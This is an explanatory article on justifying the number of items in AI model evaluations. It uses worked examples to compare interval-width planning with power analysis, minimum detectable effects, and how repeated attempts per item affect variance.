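# Justifying the sample size of an AI evaluation: interval width, statistical power and resource limits

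## What a sample-size justification must show

An evaluation of an AI model gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The tasks are nearly always a small selection from the ones the evaluator cares about, such as two hundred software vulnerabilities out of all those that someone might ask a model to find. A different selection would have produced a somewhat different score, and so would a second run on the same tasks, because language models do not answer identically every time. More tasks make the score steadier, but they require more money and computing time, and often more expert labour to write and grade. In a sample-size justification, the evaluator explains why the chosen number of tasks is enough. In *Sample Size Justification*, a review written for psychologists but applicable to any quantitative study, Lakens (2022) describes the aim as explaining how the data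 will be informative given the researcher's "inferential goals", meaning what the researcher hopes to conclude from the data.

### A score of 120 out of 200

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 120, a score of 60%. Each task is an *item*, and each run of the model on an item is an *attempt*. One reader of the score wants to know how capable the model is. Another wants to know whether it can solve more than half of all tasks of this kind, perhaps because a safety policy attaches consequences to that level. A third wants to know whether it is better than its predecessor, which solved 110 of the same 200 tasks.

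Take capability first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar items. On that assumption the score has a *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When each item counts as either solved or not, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035,

where p is the score and n the number of items. That is 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a *half-width* of 6.8 points, and going that far in each direction from 60% gives a 95% *confidence interval* of about 53% to 67%. The 95% describes the method: if evaluators repeated the study many times with fresh items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not.

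The capability estimate is therefore 60%, give or take 7 points. That may be precise enough to decide whether the model is any use at all in this domain, but it is too coarse to track improvements of 3 points from one release to the next.

The evaluator can be more confident about the 50% level, because the whole interval lies above it. The evaluator tests a *null hypothesis*, that the true rate is 50%, against an *alternative hypothesis*, that it is something else. If the null hypothesis were true, a score at least this far from 50% would occur about one time in two hundred. By convention, a result is significant when that probability is below 5%. The evaluator therefore rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the model's true rate is above 50%.

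The comparison with the predecessor is the least precise. The older model's score of 55% also has a standard error of 3.5 points. Because the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 4.9 points. The 5-point difference therefore has a half-width of 9.7 points and an interval from −4.7 to +14.7, so the new model could be far better than the old one or slightly worse.

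Treating the scores as independent ignores the fact that both models faced the same items. A *paired comparison* compares the two models item by item. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this for AI evaluations because it cancels the noise that the two sets of results share. How much it helps here depends on how often the models disagreed. If only the new model got 23 items right and only the old one got 13 right, the half-width falls to 5.8 points and it remains unclear whether the new model is better. If the split was 15 to 5, the half-width falls to 4.3 points and the new model is significantly better. The totals are 120 and 110 in both cases, so readers who saw only the totals couldn't tell which result applied.

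Running the model more times on each item is no substitute for adding items. If the model ran five times on each of the 200 tasks, entering n = 1,000 in the formula would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. Miller points out that this is wrong because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Repetition averages out the model's inconsistency but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which items were sampled. In his illustration, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, five attempts per item would reduce the standard error of a 200-item evaluation from 3.5 points to 2.4, and no number of attempts would bring it below 2.0.

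### Errors, power and the effect that matters

All of this applies once there is a result. The evaluator has to choose the number of items before then, and so has to plan for the ways the study could mislead.

A test can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive*, or Type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, as when the evaluator concludes that the model is above 50% but its true rate is exactly 50%. A *false negative*, or Type II error, is a non-significant result when the alternative hypothesis is true. The evaluator sets the false-positive rate by choosing the significance level, and the usual 5% is only a convention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) requires 0.5% for novel causal claims in the trials it covers. At that level, whether the score of 120 out of 200 is significant would depend on which of two acceptable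 tests the evaluator ran, because the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.47% and the exact binomial test gives 0.57%.

The false-negative rate depends on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows in advance. *Power* is therefore defined as the probability that a test gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. For 200 items tested against 50% at the 5% level, power is about 81% if the model's true rate is 60%, and about 29% if it is 55%. Readers can't interpret a report of "80% power" unless the evaluator also states the effect size.

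It is often more useful to fix the power and calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a given sample size detects with that power. With 200 items and 80% power, it is a little under 10 points above the 50% level. The smallest *observed* difference that would be significant is about 7 points, but a model whose true rate was 57% would reach significance in only about half of such studies. Lakens gives this smaller threshold the confusingly similar name "minimal statistically detectable effect".

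Comparisons also have minimum detectable effects, which can be large. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports one of 8.3 points for a paired comparison of two methods of choosing which frames a model sees when it answers questions about long videos. The two methods disagreed on 35 of the 200 items, split 18 to 17. For the unpaired comparison of the model with its predecessor, the minimum detectable effect is about 14 points.

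Whether 14 points is acceptable depends on the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest effect that would change a decision. If a 5-point improvement would lead a developer to repeat its safety testing, a design that reliably finds only 14-point improvements is too small. A sample can also be large enough to detect differences that are too small to matter. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that in a large sample a very small difference can be statistically significant. With 20,000 items per model, a one-point gap between scores near 60% would be statistically significant but might not matter to anyone. The evaluator has to set the smallest effect of interest from its consequences, without considering how many items are available. Otherwise it merely restates the minimum detectable effect. In the textbook version of his article *Sample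 Size Justification*, Lakens says that the strongest possible justification is based on an explicit statement of the smallest effect of interest.

### Lakens's six justifications

Lakens distinguishes six ways researchers account for a sample size. The right-hand column below shows what each might look like for the 200-item evaluation.

| Justification | When it applies | What the evaluator might write |
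|---|---|---|
| Whole population | The population is finite and the researcher can measure nearly all of it | "These 200 tasks are the only ones our claim concerns." |
| Resource constraints | Limited resources are the main reason for the number | "Our experts had time to grade 200 transcripts." |
| Accuracy | The question concerns the size of some quantity | "We wanted a half-width of no more than 7 points." |
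| A-priori power analysis | The question is whether a test can reject certain effects | "We wanted 80% power against 50% if the true rate is 60%." |
| Heuristics | The researcher follows a rule of thumb or a norm | "Evaluations in this area usually have about 200 items." |
| None | The researcher has no reason for the number, or no clear goal | "We did not plan the number of items." |

Accuracy and a-priori power analysis correspond to the *precision-based* and *power-based* justifications, and either can be converted into the other arithmetically. AI evaluations mostly use these two and the *resource-constrained* justification. The others need more care than you would expect from their short descriptions.

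An evaluator who runs every item in a frontier benchmark usually still needs to account for sampling uncertainty, because the items stand in for some ability outside the benchmark. Lakens notes that a researcher who has measured the whole population needs no hypothesis test or confidence interval, because there is nobody left to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar items. Running the full set measures benchmark accuracy exactly, apart from the model's variation between attempts, but leaves generalized accuracy uncertain. NIST observes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing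 significantly in generalized accuracy.

Sample-size heuristics have a poor record. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens recalls that when he began his doctorate in 2005, it was common to recruit 15 participants per condition. Everybody assumed that the literature contained a reason for this, but he later concluded that there was none. Miller's suggestion that new AI evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions could become a similar heuristic. He bases it on a worked example that needs 969 questions. That figure is sound for his inputs, which include a paired comparison, a 3-point difference to detect, 80% power and no noise from the model's own inconsistency. With the other inputs unchanged, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 350 questions, and detecting a 1-point difference would take over 8,700. An evaluator who cites the 1,000 without checking the inputs is adopting Miller's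 goal, which may differ from their own.

The list of justifications is not ranked from good to bad, even though it includes admitting to having none. Lakens holds that the value of the data depends on whether the sample size lets researchers reach their inferential goals, whichever justification they chose. He notes that a power analysis based on a wildly optimistic effect size can produce a nearly useless study. An evaluation that stopped at 200 items because the money ran out can still be informative. Whether 200 items are enough therefore depends on what the evaluation is for.

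An evaluator can use more than one of the six justifications. Resource limits are practically always present, so Lakens counts them as at least a secondary justification in every study. An evaluator with money for 300 items could say so, add that the half-width will be at most 5.7 points, and report the power against whatever threshold matters. When one sample has to serve several tests, it should be large enough for the most demanding one. *Sample Size Justification* gives the example of an experiment that needs 133 participants per group to detect an effect of a certain size and 136 per group to show that any effect is smaller than that, so the researcher should recruit 136 per group.

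### An estimate, a verdict or a comparison

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Like Lakens, it starts with the purpose of the evaluation, such as comparing the capabilities of different models or assessing one model's potential for misuse in cyberattacks. It advises balancing statistical power against cost when choosing the number of items, and using power analysis where possible. Power analysis suits an evaluator who has an effect to detect, but one who only wants to report how often a model completes some class of task needs to plan for the width of an interval.

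For choosing a sample size, claims based on evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) fall into three groups. Some are estimates, such as that the model completes about 60% of these tasks. Others place the model above or below the threshold at which its developer has promised to act. The rest compare a model with its predecessor or a rival, or compare people who work with the model with people who work without it.

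The same items can be enough to support one of these claims and far too few for another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines safety benchmarks, which send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and considers models that respond unsafely about 1% of the time. HarmBench, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, has 400 prompts, which gives it 18.7% power to detect that one model has half the unsafe-response rate of another. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, roughly nine times as many, even with a one-sided test. Bounding a single model's rate takes far fewer. If a model gave no unsafe answer to any of the 400 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.75%, again assuming that the prompts are a random draw. A developer whose policy set the limit at 1% could then report that the model met it.

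## The two calculations and how one converts into the other

Precision-based and power-based planning both set a limit on the standard error, which shrinks as the evaluator adds items. A sample size that meets a target for precision therefore always meets some target for power, and vice versa, and the evaluator can calculate the corresponding target.

### Two formulas from one standard error

Let V be the variance of a single observation, which measures how far individual results scatter around their average. For an item that a model either solves or fails, V = p(1 − p), where p is the model's true success rate. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50%, so an evaluator who doesn't know p can safely plan with 0.25. If two models each attempt a separate set of n items, V is the sum of their two variances. In a paired comparison, where both models attempt the same n items, V is the variance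 of the item-by-item differences. The standard error of an average, or of a difference between averages, is √(V/n).

The half-width E is z standard errors, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, so E = z√(V/n). Rearranging gives

n = z²V/E².

For a half-width of 5 points with V = 0.25, the required sample size is 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 items. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 384 for the same inputs, which leaves the half-width slightly above 5 points. Because the half-width E is squared, halving it takes four times as many items.

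The power formula needs one more step. Suppose the evaluator tests whether a model's success rate differs from some null value, and the true rate is higher than that value by d. The result is significant if the estimate lies more than z_α/2 standard errors from the null value, where α is the significance level and z_α/2 is 1.96 when α is 5%. The estimate itself varies around the true rate. Its chance of clearing the significance line is therefore

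power = Φ(d/SE − z_α/2),

where SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To have power of 1 − β, the expression in brackets must equal z_β, which is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Substituting √(V/n) for SE and rearranging gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²V/d².

With V = 0.25, detecting an effect of 5 points requires 785 items for 80% power and 1,051 for 90%. A one-sided test would use 1.645 instead of 1.96 and require fewer items.

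The formula ignores the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. *RAISE* (2026), a paper on costly signals from language models, notes this approximation when it derives the same formula. At 80% power, the omitted probability is about one in a million. The omission matters only when the true effect is close to zero. For d = 0, the formula gives 2.5%, but the false-positive rate of a two-sided test is 5%.

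The table compares the three sample sizes, all with V = 0.25.

| Items | Half-width | Power against a 5-point effect | Minimum detectable effect, 80% power | Minimum detectable effect, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 5.0 points | 50% | 7.1 points | 8.3 points |
| 785 | 3.5 points | 80% | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,051 | 3.0 points | 90% | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

### Why a half-width equal to the effect gives 50% power

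A sample of 385 items estimates a rate to within 5 points but has only an even chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A two-sided 5% test is significant when the 95% interval excludes the null value, which happens when the estimate is more than one half-width away from it. If the half-width and the true effect are both 5 points, the true value is exactly at the significance threshold. The estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it, so half of such studies miss the effect. In the power formula, d/SE equals z_α/2, so power is Φ(0) = 0.5.

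One test in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four preregistered studies of the software around a language model, comes very close to this case. The test succeeds if the lower end of a confidence interval lies above −5 points. If the true value is zero, the planned power with an ordinary 95% interval is 0.52, which the paper describes as rough. This power implies a half-width of about 4.9 points, almost the same as the margin. The test belongs to a family of 13, and the study widens its intervals to allow for that, which cuts the planned power to 0.19. Reaching 80% power would take about 1.9 times the planned number of observations with the ordinary interval and about 3.4 times with the wider one.

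To convert the n that gives a chosen half-width into the n needed to detect an effect of the same size with adequate power, the evaluator multiplies it by ((z_α/2 + z_β)/z_α/2)², which is 2.04 for 80% power and 2.74 for 90%. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the half-width formula and enter a half-width of 0.70 times the effect for 80% power or 0.60 times for 90%. If the set of items is fixed, the evaluator can calculate the half-width and multiply it by 1.43 to get the minimum detectable effect at 80% power, or by 1.65 at 90%.

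Maxwell, Kelley and Rausch (2008), in *Sample Size Planning for Statistical Power and Accuracy in Parameter Estimation*, take the same rule from earlier work by Goodman and Berlin and use it to show that an adequately powered study may reveal little about the size of an effect. With 64 people in each of two groups, a study has 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the observed difference is exactly 0.5 standard deviations, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85. By psychologists' conventional labels, the effect could be smaller than "small" or larger than "large".

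Precision does not always require a larger sample than power, although examples like this can suggest that it does. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that estimating a standardised difference to within 0.20 takes 193 people per group, while detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 63. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* similarly gives 692 people per group to estimate a difference between 30% and 40% to within 5 points, but 477 to detect it with 90% power. Precision takes more people in both cases because the half-width is no more than half the effect. When the half-width equals the effect, detection takes more. Naqvi and colleagues give 393 per group for detecting a difference of 0.2, which is 2.04 times 193, and estimating the library's 10-point difference to within 10 points would take only 173 per group.

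Confusing width with half-width can also leave an evaluation underpowered. *Precision and sample size*, a chapter in an online statistics course, advises that the interval's width, meaning its full width, should not exceed the smallest effect of interest. For a 5-point effect, that is a half-width of 2.5 points, which takes 1,537 items and gives 97.5% power. Someone who read "width" as half-width would plan 385 items and have 50% power, while believing they had followed the advice.

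The conversion also works on published intervals. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a benchmark for drift between AI models that use the same stored memory, found a difference of 0.009 between two methods, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. Multiplying the half-width, 0.0235, by 1.43 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.034. The paper's own figure, based on typical standard errors across its comparisons, is about 0.033, or three to four times the observed difference. It concludes that there may be no true effect, or one too small for 172 cases to detect. The interval alone supports the same conclusion, because it includes both zero and effects of 0.03.

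The conversion works only if the interval and the test use the same standard error. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models, but only 35 have 95% intervals that exclude zero. This is probably because the intervals come from a method for independent groups (Agresti-Caffo), whereas the paper's power calculation is for McNemar's test, which uses paired answers. The average interval is 5.7 points wide, which converts to a detectable effect of 4.1 points, but the paired test may well detect smaller effects.

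### Expected width and assured width

The half-width formula uses the variance that the evaluator expects, but the eventual interval uses the variance in the data. If the results are more scattered than expected, the interval is wider than planned. The formula therefore controls the *expected width*, and roughly half of all studies will get a wider interval than planned. Kelley, Maxwell and Rausch (2003), in *Obtaining Power or Obtaining Precision*, distinguish this method from a modification that gives an *assured width*, meaning that the interval will be no wider than specified with a probability that the researcher chooses, such as 80%. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* describes the expected-width method as the special case in which that probability is 50%.

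For success rates with hundreds of items, the difference is slight. The University of Virginia Library simulated its 692-per-group design 2,000 times. The interval's full width met the 10-point target in 54% of runs, but the widest interval was only 10.2 points. About ten more people per group would raise the share of runs meeting the target to roughly 80%. If an evaluator is estimating a single model's success rate and planned with V = 0.25, the ordinary interval cannot be wider than planned, because the variance in the data cannot exceed 0.25.

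For small samples of grades or completion times, the width formula gives too few observations. With z = 1.96, it gives 16 for estimating an average to within half a standard deviation. With so few, the interval should use the t distribution, which makes it somewhat wider, and only about 41% of studies would then meet the target. An 80% chance of meeting it takes 22 observations. For a half-width of a fifth of a standard deviation, the formula gives 97 observations, and an 80% chance takes 110. Kupper and Hafner (1989), in *How Appropriate are Popular Sample Size Formulas?*, found that certain width-based formulas severely underestimate the required sample, while the usual power formulas do well even for small samples.

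A sample size that gives an 80% chance of achieving the target width does not give 80% power. *Introduction to Power and Sample Size Analysis*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, treats the half-width as analogous to the effect size, and the probability of achieving it as analogous to power. But assurance of the width protects against a sample that is unusually scattered, while power protects against an estimate that falls short of the true effect, which requires a much larger increase in sample size. In the library's example, the extra assurance took ten more people per group, whereas going from 50% to 80% power doubles the sample. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* uses "assurance" in a third sense, to mean the probability that a trial will succeed, averaged over what the researchers believe about the true effect.

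### Should interval width replace power?

Statisticians argue about the two calculations even though they are closely related. In *The tyranny of power*, Bland (2009) called for medical researchers to abandon power calculations and plan for interval width, though he credited power calculations with ending an era of tiny studies. In September 1972, the median sample size in *The Lancet*'s reports on individual patients was 33, and the only reason any report gave for its sample size was that those patients were available. In September 2007, the median was 3,116.

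Bland's main complaint is that researchers plan studies with power calculations, while medical journals insist that they report confidence intervals. He argues that they should plan for confidence intervals as well. He also thinks that the effect in a power calculation is usually guesswork. When asked how big a difference they want to detect, inexperienced researchers often answer "Any difference at all", but no sample is large enough for that. A power calculation also requires researchers to name one primary outcome, which many later change, sometimes after seeing the results. With interval widths, they could list the precision they expect for every important outcome.

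His example is a trial he helped plan, the International Carotid Stenting Study. It compared two treatments for a narrowed artery in the neck, surgery and stenting, which the investigators expected to have similar results. The protocol set the sample at 1,500 patients and justified it mainly by precision. The interval for the difference between treatments would be ±3.0 percentage points for stroke, heart attack or death within 30 days, and ±3.3 points for death or disabling stroke over three years. Bland could not leave power out altogether, so the protocol also gave the differences the trial had 80% power to detect, which were 4.7 points for the first outcome and 5.1 for the second.

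Those detectable differences are about 1.57 and 1.55 times the half-widths, not 1.43 times, because the two calculations assume different variances. The protocol's half-widths correspond to event rates of about 9.7% and 12%, the same in both arms. The detectable difference, however, is calculated on the assumption that the treatments differ, and if one arm has a higher event rate, its variance is higher too. With 12% in one arm and 17.1% in the other, the formula gives exactly the protocol's 5.1 points. If stenting had been safer than surgery, the variance would have fallen, and the trial could have detected a reduction of about 4.3 points from 12%. For evaluations with success rates near 50%, the variance barely changes and 1.43 is accurate. At low rates, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model answers, the evaluator should calculate the detectable effect separately for an increase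 and a decrease.

In *Holding onto power*, Metcalfe (2011) replied that Bland's proposal is much the same calculation without the multiplier that raises power above 50%. If researchers make the half-width equal to the smallest difference that matters, a true difference of that size has a 50% chance of going undetected, because the estimate will fall below the true value half the time. Metcalfe also argued that Bland's method still requires researchers to define an important difference. If the interval is supposed to exclude unimportant effects, researchers must decide which effects are unimportant and guess where the interval will be centred.

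Some advocates of precision accept 50% power. Hopkins (2001), in *A New View of Statistics*, wants an interval too narrow to include both a worthwhile benefit and a worthwhile harm. For a correlation, with 0.10 as the smallest worthwhile effect in either direction, this takes 380 people, half the conventional number. Hopkins concedes to his critics that the power is 50%, but replies that researchers should stop caring about statistical significance. His position is consistent for someone who will report an estimate and let others weigh it, but it doesn't suit a developer who has promised to act if a test shows that a new model is more dangerous than the last.

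Metcalfe's arithmetic is right, and his objection is decisive whenever someone will use the interval as a test. An evaluator who plans a 5-point half-width and then announces whether the interval excludes zero has run a test with 50% power against a 5-point effect, regardless of how the sample size was justified. The size of the multiplier is more debatable. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who regarded a false positive as about four times as serious as a false negative and offered the ratio as a default for behavioural research. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current Sample Size Conventions*, argues that no blanket rule can declare studies with less than 80% power inadequate. Both points weaken the case for 2.04 as a universal multiplier, but leaving it out should still be a deliberate choice.

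Width-based planning requires a guess at the true effect only if the interval has to exclude a particular value, so Metcalfe goes too far when he says it always does. For estimation alone, the effect does not appear in n = z²V/E², although it can influence V. Maxwell and colleagues count this as a major advantage, since researchers find the effect size the hardest input to specify.

Bland's argument for consistency holds when the question is about magnitude. Maxwell and colleagues contrast two studies. In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, competing theories disagreed about whether people would rate a dull task more highly after receiving $1 or $20. Only the direction of the difference mattered, so it was right to plan for power. In the second study, a power calculation would have been irrelevant, because nobody doubts that scores on a graduate admissions test correlate positively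 with success in graduate school. The open question is how strong the correlation is, and a correlation of 0.40 among 100 students leaves an interval from 0.22 to 0.55. Estimating how often a frontier model completes a class of tasks is usually like the second study, because everyone already knows that the rate is above zero.

Bland's hope of doing without a primary outcome is less convincing. Listing the expected half-widths for ten outcomes is harmless and more informative than giving a single power figure. But if readers then pick out whichever interval excludes zero, they have carried out ten tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. His approach also still requires judgements about importance. He accepts that researchers must decide whether an interval is narrow enough to be worth having, and it is hard to see how they could do so without knowing which differences matter.

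Many evaluations need to establish both the direction and the magnitude of a difference. Cesana and Antonelli (2016), in *Sample size calculations in clinical research*, start with the sample that power requires and increase it until the study has at least an 80% chance of achieving both significance and adequate precision, which takes about 20% more participants. They object on ethical grounds to methods that quadruple the size of a trial to get a narrow interval, because more patients then receive the inferior treatment. That objection does not apply to benchmark items, where a larger sample only takes more money and labour.

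### Where the target comes from

Both formulas need a number that cannot be derived statistically, either the half-width or the effect. Bland describes a common way of avoiding the decision. Researchers work out how many participants they can recruit, calculate the difference that this sample can detect, and then claim that this is the difference they wanted to detect. He adds that they seldom describe this process in their grant applications. An AI evaluator with 400 items would calculate a minimum detectable effect of 7 points and write that the aim had been to detect a 7-point effect. This matters if a 5-point effect would have changed the decision, because the evaluation has only 52% power to detect one. Planning for precision doesn't prevent the problem, since the evaluator could just as easily claim that ±4.9 points was the precision required. Either figure is fine to report if it is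 presented as a consequence of having 400 items.

A related mistake is to justify a sample size with the effect that the study found. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tests whether the phrasing of a question changes language models' ethical decisions, with 30 samples for each of four phrasings. It concludes that this sample size is justified because the observed value of 0.52 exceeds the minimum detectable effect of 0.30. Naqvi and colleagues note that power calculated after a study adds no information to the p-value, the probability that researchers compare with the 5% level. In a simple two-sided test, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an "observed power" of 50% whatever the sample size, for the same reason that power is 50% when the interval's half-width equals the effect.

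The evaluator should plan for the smallest effect of interest, rather than try to predict the true effect. Maxwell and colleagues quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares the researcher to an astronomer choosing a telescope. The astronomer doesn't know how bright undiscovered stars will be, but decides how much to spend based on how faint a star they want to find. Bland mentions a trial of larval therapy for leg ulcers in which the researchers asked patients what difference in healing time mattered to them, but he says researchers more often choose the difference themselves.

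*Giving less power to statistical power* (Higgs and Amrhein, 2025) offers the most practical method for choosing a target interval width. Before the study, researchers draw up a "quantitative backdrop", a number line on which they mark what each range of results would mean in practice. In the paper's example, a drug must lower average blood pressure by at least 10 units to be clinically relevant, a reduction of less than 6 units is clearly not relevant, and the range from 6 to 10 is a grey area. The two clear regions are 4 units apart, so an interval narrower than 4 units can never overlap both of them. Researchers can therefore aim for a width below 4 units and give a reason for it that a clinician can dispute.

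The same method would work for a model's success rate. Suppose a developer decides that a rate below 40% calls for no action and a rate above 50% calls for stronger safeguards. To keep the interval from touching both regions, its full width must be less than 10 points, so the half-width must be less than 5 and the evaluator needs 385 items. A power calculation for telling 50% from 40% would give 197 items at 80% power. But with 197 items, an observed score of 45% would have an interval from 38% to 52%, which overlaps both regions and so would not tell the developer what to do. With 385 items, the interval would run from 40% to 50%. That result would still be inconclusive, which Higgs and Amrhein accept will sometimes happen, but it would rule out both of the clear cases.

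Higgs and Amrhein warn that precision planning can easily become "a typical power calculation in disguise" if researchers then check only whether the interval contains zero. They also advise against taking the boundaries from a pilot study. If a pilot in the blood-pressure example suggested a reduction of 3 units, that would not justify enlarging the main study to detect 3 units, because a reduction of that size is not clinically relevant. Pilot and published results can also overestimate the effect. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals favour significant results and small studies reach significance mostly when they overestimate. If an evaluator planned for a 10-point effect based on such a result, but 5 points would have mattered, the 197 items would give about 29% power to detect the smaller effect.

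A pilot can provide the variance, V. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot with the planned model, tasks and prompts, and then adding a margin to the sample size because the estimate is uncertain. E and d cannot come from data in this way. If researchers cannot say which results would count as large or small in practice, Higgs and Amrhein think they should admit that they cannot yet justify a sample size and treat the study as exploratory.

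## Estimating a capability: planning for interval width

To estimate a success rate, evaluators can calculate the sample size directly from the width formula, which gave 385 items for a half-width of 5 percentage points. That figure applies when the items are independent and the model attempts each one once, and few frontier evaluations meet these conditions. Evaluators run several attempts per item, take several items from the same document or codebase, and start with only a rough idea of the success rate.

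Suppose a team wants to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often a model can find vulnerabilities in open-source software. The team can start from a sample size of 385 and adjust it one step at a time.

### These items, or all items like them

The team first has to decide whether its percentage will describe accuracy on only the items in hand (NIST's "benchmark accuracy") or on all items like them ("generalized accuracy"). This choice affects the interval's width because selecting items adds error only to an estimate of generalized accuracy.

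NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, compared ways of calculating the interval, using 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The usual method divides the standard deviation of the item results by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are much too wide because the method treats differences between the items as error even though the items are fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods produced similar point estimates for each model, so the choice of method affected only the width.

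NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which treat the difficulty of each item as random and estimate how widely difficulties vary. These models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. They rest on more assumptions than simple averaging, although the evaluator can check some of them against the results. It is safer to plan with the ordinary formula, because nobody can tell in advance how much a mixed model will narrow the interval.

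The mixed models also estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for the 22 AI models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models. Using labels like these to fix the proportions of "easy" and "hard" items would therefore do little to reduce sampling error.

Neither kind of accuracy supports claims about a broader ability. *Validity*, a chapter of an online book from Stanford University, discusses inferring "strong reasoning ability" from a model passing 430 of 500 questions. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 83% to 89%. More questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not show whether the model reasons well on differently worded questions, in other formats or in real use.

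The vulnerability team wants to describe software in general, so it plans for generalized accuracy.

### Item differences and attempt noise

Let x be the model's chance of solving a given item on any one attempt. Some items have a high x and others a low one, and the variance of x across items is the part of V that comes from item selection. Even when x is fixed, the result of a single attempt varies, with variance x(1 − x). Miller adds the two parts:

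V = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x).

If the model attempts each item once and either solves it or fails, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p). Their relative sizes start to matter when the model makes K attempts per item and the evaluator averages them, because averaging divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

In Miller's illustration, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The attempt noise, which is the average of x(1 − x), is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or two thirds of the total variance of 1/4. Two attempts per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds.

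| Attempts per item | V | Items for ±5 points, all similar items | Half-width with 200 items, all similar items | Half-width with 200 items, these items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 385 | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 2 | 0.167 | 257 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 0.125 | 193 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 6 | 0.111 | 171 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 129 | 4.0 points | 0 |

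Repeated attempts may help much less than this in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If x were spread evenly, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only two tasks in seven.

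Suppose that x is 1 for the first third, 0 for the second, and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. Var(x) is 0.194 and attempt noise only 0.056, so even unlimited attempts would cut the variance by just 22%. This assumption somewhat exaggerates the split, because a model with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed on all six attempts about half the time. Even so, an evaluator who relied on Miller's illustration for tasks like these would greatly overestimate how much repeated attempts would help.

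The division can also differ between tasks with the same score. NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra attempts per question would therefore help more with the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

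A pilot can estimate the two parts if it includes at least two attempts per item. To estimate the attempt noise, the evaluator multiplies each item's observed success rate by one minus that rate and by K/(K − 1), then averages the results across items. To estimate Var(x), the evaluator takes the variance of the items' success rates and subtracts the attempt noise divided by K. If a pilot with four attempts per item gave attempt noise of 0.08 and a variance between success rates of 0.17, Var(x) would be 0.15. Going from one attempt to four would then reduce V by about a quarter, from 0.23 to 0.17. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an extra attempt costs relative to an extra item.

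With several attempts per item, the standard error has to be calculated from the variance of the item averages. The p(1 − p) shortcut works only when every score is 0 or 1, and with fractional scores it tends to make the interval too wide. Miller finds this error in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

Some evaluations can avoid attempt noise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can set x to the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. This doesn't work for agents, or for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

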